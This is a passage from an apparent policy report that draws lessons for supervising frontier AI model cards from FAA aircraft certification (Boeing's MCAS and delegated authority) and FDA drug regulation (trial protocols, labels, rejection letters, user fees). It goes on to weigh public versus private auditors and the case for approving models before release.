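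Reporting a concern to the FAA would not always have been enough either. The committee found that FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

### What the inquiries found and what Congress changed

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But it found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old design, and that the agency had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the ODA system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, but the inspector general's website still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on changed products.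 The House committee was harsher, concluding that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

When the FAA reviewed the redesigned MAX, it decided whether the changes complied instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing, according to HSToday. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its strength among the safety issues the agency addressed. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing still improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. A regulator's own test can produce unreliable results if the company can coach the participants. The European Commission's power to make a developer switch off logging during tests addresses a similar problem.

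The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Before the FAA delegates decisions on a critical new feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

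The duty to disclose is the most useful of these changes for a supervisor of model cards. The FAA could have asked for the 10-second result at any time but did not know it existed. A power to request documents, like the one the European Commission has over AI developers, therefore needs to come with a duty on the company to volunteer results that contradict its safety case.

### Boeing's delegation in 2025 and 2026

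The FAA kept delegation and renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but later returned that work in stages (FAA 2026). From September 2025 the agency and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months of comparable findings on production quality, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all of them from 20 July 2026.

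Having company and government inspectors work alternating weeks was a cheap way to compare them, and an AI supervisor could compare private verifiers with its own staff in a similar way. However, Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and the exercise tested inspections of finished aircraft, so it provided little evidence about whether Boeing's staff would report a flaw in a new design.

Government certification does not guarantee that an aircraft is safe either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself at the time, but the fault was behind the cabin wall, where a final inspection would not reveal it. The FAA now says that delegating certificates frees its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they have a better chance of catching such a mistake.

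### What a drug company must hand over

Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a protocol for the trial. The protocol sets out who will take part, what dose they will receive, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the results. The company may start after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Most later trials must also appear in a public register.

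A protocol makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. Turner and colleagues showed why this matters in a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper comparing the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published articles. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of them. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA considered 51% positive.

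AI developers have the same freedom to choose, and the choice of a single scoring rule can change a result by a large factor, as it did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had registered its rule with a supervisor before running such a test, readers would know that it had not picked the result it preferred. It could still have reported the other figures as additional analyses.

When the company applies for approval, it submits data on individual patients as well as averages. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others, for example to see whether the benefit disappears when they account for patients who dropped out. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals, often those that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results, and compare patients' records with the submitted data. The agency can also inspect the factories. For an AI test, the equivalent would be a record of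 every attempt, including failed runs and refusals, and a visit to check that the record matches the company's logs.

### The label as a model card

A drug's label is the closest thing medicine has to a model card. It is written for doctors, can run to dozens of pages, and describes the approved uses, doses, warnings, side effects and main trials in a fixed order. The company writes the first draft, but the FDA can insist on changes to any sentence before it approves the drug. The FDA can also put the most serious risks in a box at the top. That power would have prevented the kind of reassuring headline that Simula's reviewers found above a worrying result in Anthropic's card.

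The label also limits what the company may claim elsewhere. The government can prosecute the company for promoting the drug for a use the label does not cover. No comparable rule ties an AI developer's marketing to its system card, so OpenAI could leave the harness out of its launch post for Astra.

Once the FDA approves a drug, the company can usually strengthen a warning immediately and then ask the agency to confirm the change, but it needs permission before weakening one. This rule would suit model cards well, since developers could warn users about a new problem within hours but could not delete an old warning without permission.

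Labels can still be wrong, because trials miss some harms. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a long trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had no power to order label changes, so it had spent more than a year negotiating an earlier warning with Merck. Congress gave the FDA that power in 2007. A supervisor that could only recommend corrections to a model card would face similar delays.

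### What companies say about rejections

If the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" with its reasons. For years the FDA usually kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients relied on the company's account.

In a 2015 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, Lurie and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release matched none of the FDA's statements. The releases included 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. Of the 32 letters that called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, the company's release mentioned this for 19. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one release disclosed this.

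A later study found that companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA refuses to review an incomplete application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, counted 644 reasons for refusal in 103 letters. Companies had disclosed only 16 of the letters and 5% of the reasons, though most of the reasons concerned scientific problems.

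A press release is shorter than a regulator's letter and will always omit some points, but that does not excuse leaving out deaths. These companies knew that the FDA had a written record that might contradict them. AI developers have more freedom to leave things out, because their outside testers' findings are often confidential.

The FDA has recently begun to publish the letters itself. In July 2025 it released more than 200 and called the policy "radical transparency". Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, points out that all of them concerned drugs the FDA later approved, and that most were already public. In September the FDA also published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release new ones promptly.

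A lawyer told RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, that the prompt release the FDA had promised might violate its own disclosure rules. The FDA's *Complete Response Letters* cites freedom of information law and the main federal law on drugs as its authority. In April 2026 the agency paused publication after an unnamed drug company filed a petition. It resumed on 10 July with 14 letters, days after confirming the pause to Fierce Biotech.

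*FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns the firm's clients that investors can now compare a company's statements with the FDA's reasons for not approving a drug and cite the differences in court. An AI supervisor could have the same effect by publishing its own short letter about each model card. It would need a clear legal right to do so from the start, or one company's objection could stop publication for months.

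### Who pays for drug reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Maryanne Demasi reported in the *BMJ* in 2022 that industry fees covered 65% of the FDA's budget for human drugs.

The fees sped up reviews, which often took more than two years before 1992. The FDA now aims to finish most standard reviews within about a year of receiving the application. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient agency, so the FDA has a weaker conflict of interest than an auditor whose client can replace it.

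Critics have a better argument about the conditions attached to the money. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its deadlines and other targets with the industry. The current programme expires in September 2027. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose many of its reviewers, so it has a strong reason to reach agreement with the industry.

Deadlines may also affect decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a rushed reviewer would plausibly miss more problems. An AI body could reduce this risk if a law set its fees and its reviewers could extend a deadline when a company sends evidence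 late.

Neither agency is independent of the president, who nominates both heads and can dismiss them. The FAA's administrator has a five-year term, but the FDA's commissioner has no fixed term.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Medicines | Airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the regulator see test plans in advance? | Yes, for every trial in people | Yes, in certification plans | Not as a rule |
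| Who examines raw results? | The FDA | The FAA or the manufacturer's delegated staff | Mostly the developer |
| Is approval needed before release? | Yes | Yes | No, in the US and EU |
| How fast does the product change? | The formula rarely changes | New versions take years | Models and safeguards can change within weeks |
| How many specialists does the regulator have? | Thousands | More than a thousand | Dozens in the EU |
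| Can tests measure harm before use? | Common side effects, yes; rare ones, often not | Most mechanical failures, yes | Some misuse and errors, but not the chance of a catastrophe |

A supervisor could adopt the first two practices without the third. Developers would register their main tests in advance and submit the raw results, but could still release a model whenever they liked. This would make a card's accuracy much easier to check and add little work, because developers already plan their tests and keep the results. The plans could stay confidential until release so that competitors would not learn about upcoming models from them.

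The speed of change is a harder problem, but the FDA has dealt with a version of it. Makers of medical devices that use AI can submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. A frontier developer could likewise agree in advance with the supervisory body which updates need only a note in the model card and which need new tests.

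But someone has to decide whether a change is minor, and the MAX shows the risk of leaving that to the manufacturer, since Boeing gained by describing MCAS as part of an older system. US state laws and the FRONTIER Act require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, so developers have a similar reason to call a major change an update. The supervisor could check by running a small set of standard tests on the old and new versions.

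### When the government should run the tests

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, use nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical devices and company accounts, to decide who should test advanced AI. Their method has three steps.

1. Judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the auditor has to see sensitive information.
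2. Consider who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose an auditor whose strengths fit. Critical work goes to a public body or to experts it appoints, and routine work can go to firms that the company selects.

Applied to AI, this approach would put government staff in charge of the most dangerous tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could run standard benchmarks and audit a company's governance and most of its security. For a model card, a private auditor might check the coding scores while a government team examined the claims about biological weapons. The limited number of government experts could then focus on the claims where a mistake could do the most damage.

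Stein and colleagues estimate that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. They found about 1,800 people doing comparable work in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices, but fewer than 30 in accounting, where private firms do most of the auditing. They then adjusted these numbers to the size of the US AI industry in 2024, $25 billion, and got 600 to 900 staff on the aviation model and 100 to 200 on the medical-device model. More than 70% of the FDA's device auditors are technical specialists.

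The researchers acknowledge that these figures are rough, because an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. They did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked well. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of aviation audits, although Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work on the MAX. Their categories show who is formally responsible, which may differ from who examines the evidence. A government that hired 800 AI auditors and then delegated 87% of the tests to developers would get much less oversight than its 800 auditors would imply.

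### The case against approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that an approval system for frontier AI deserves serious consideration, and that governments should build the necessary foundations before applying one. Hassabis's proposed body would also eventually require models to be approved.

Carpenter, the FDA scholar, and Carson Ezell make some of the best objections in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly. A drug is a defined substance with a defined use, whereas it is hard to say what an AI regulator would approve. The same model can be used for tutoring, for programming or in an autonomous agent, and other companies can add tools that its developer never tested. Many of the possible harms are also so uncertain that nobody can assign them a sensible probability.

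Simple statistics support their point about uncertainty. If a harm does not occur in *n* independent tests, the highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n

A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no case of liver failure cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Ten thousand tests of an AI model without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 3,333, which would mean 300 failures a day if people made a million similar requests daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. That assumption is less safe for AI models than for drugs, because attackers search for the rare combination of circumstances that makes a model fail, while patients do not look for ways to make a drug dangerous.

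The FDA also compares benefits and risks that fall largely on the same patients, and can measure both in one trial. The worst AI risks fall on people who never chose to use the model. That makes government intervention easier to justify, but regulators would still need a way to measure the risk. An approval based on weak tests could make the public more confident than the evidence warrants, and might help a developer defend itself after a disaster.

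Delay also harms people. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter US drug rules, introduced in 1962, had more than halved the number of new medicines and done patients more harm than good. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. But officials do have an incentive to err towards caution, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product and rarely notices the people a delayed one might have helped. Similarly, a ten-month review of an AI model that finds software flaws would leave defenders without it while attackers used a foreign or stolen alternative.

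A long review could also protect the largest companies, which can afford to wait. Approval at release comes too late for risks that arise inside the laboratory, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

These objections are strong enough to justify not putting every frontier model through the full FDA process, but they do not justify letting developers release anything. If a test gives clear evidence that a model is dangerous, for example that it can reliably help someone build a biological weapon, a supervisor can justify stopping the release without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a model, but a recall cannot retrieve copies of an open model that people have downloaded.

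The FDA's rule for starting human trials is a better fit than its rule for selling drugs. Under a similar rule, a developer would submit its draft model card, test plans and raw results, and could release the model after a fixed period unless the supervisor objected in writing. An understaffed supervisor could not block a model by failing to reply. The supervisor could demand corrections to the card during that period, but would need specific evidence of severe danger to extend it.
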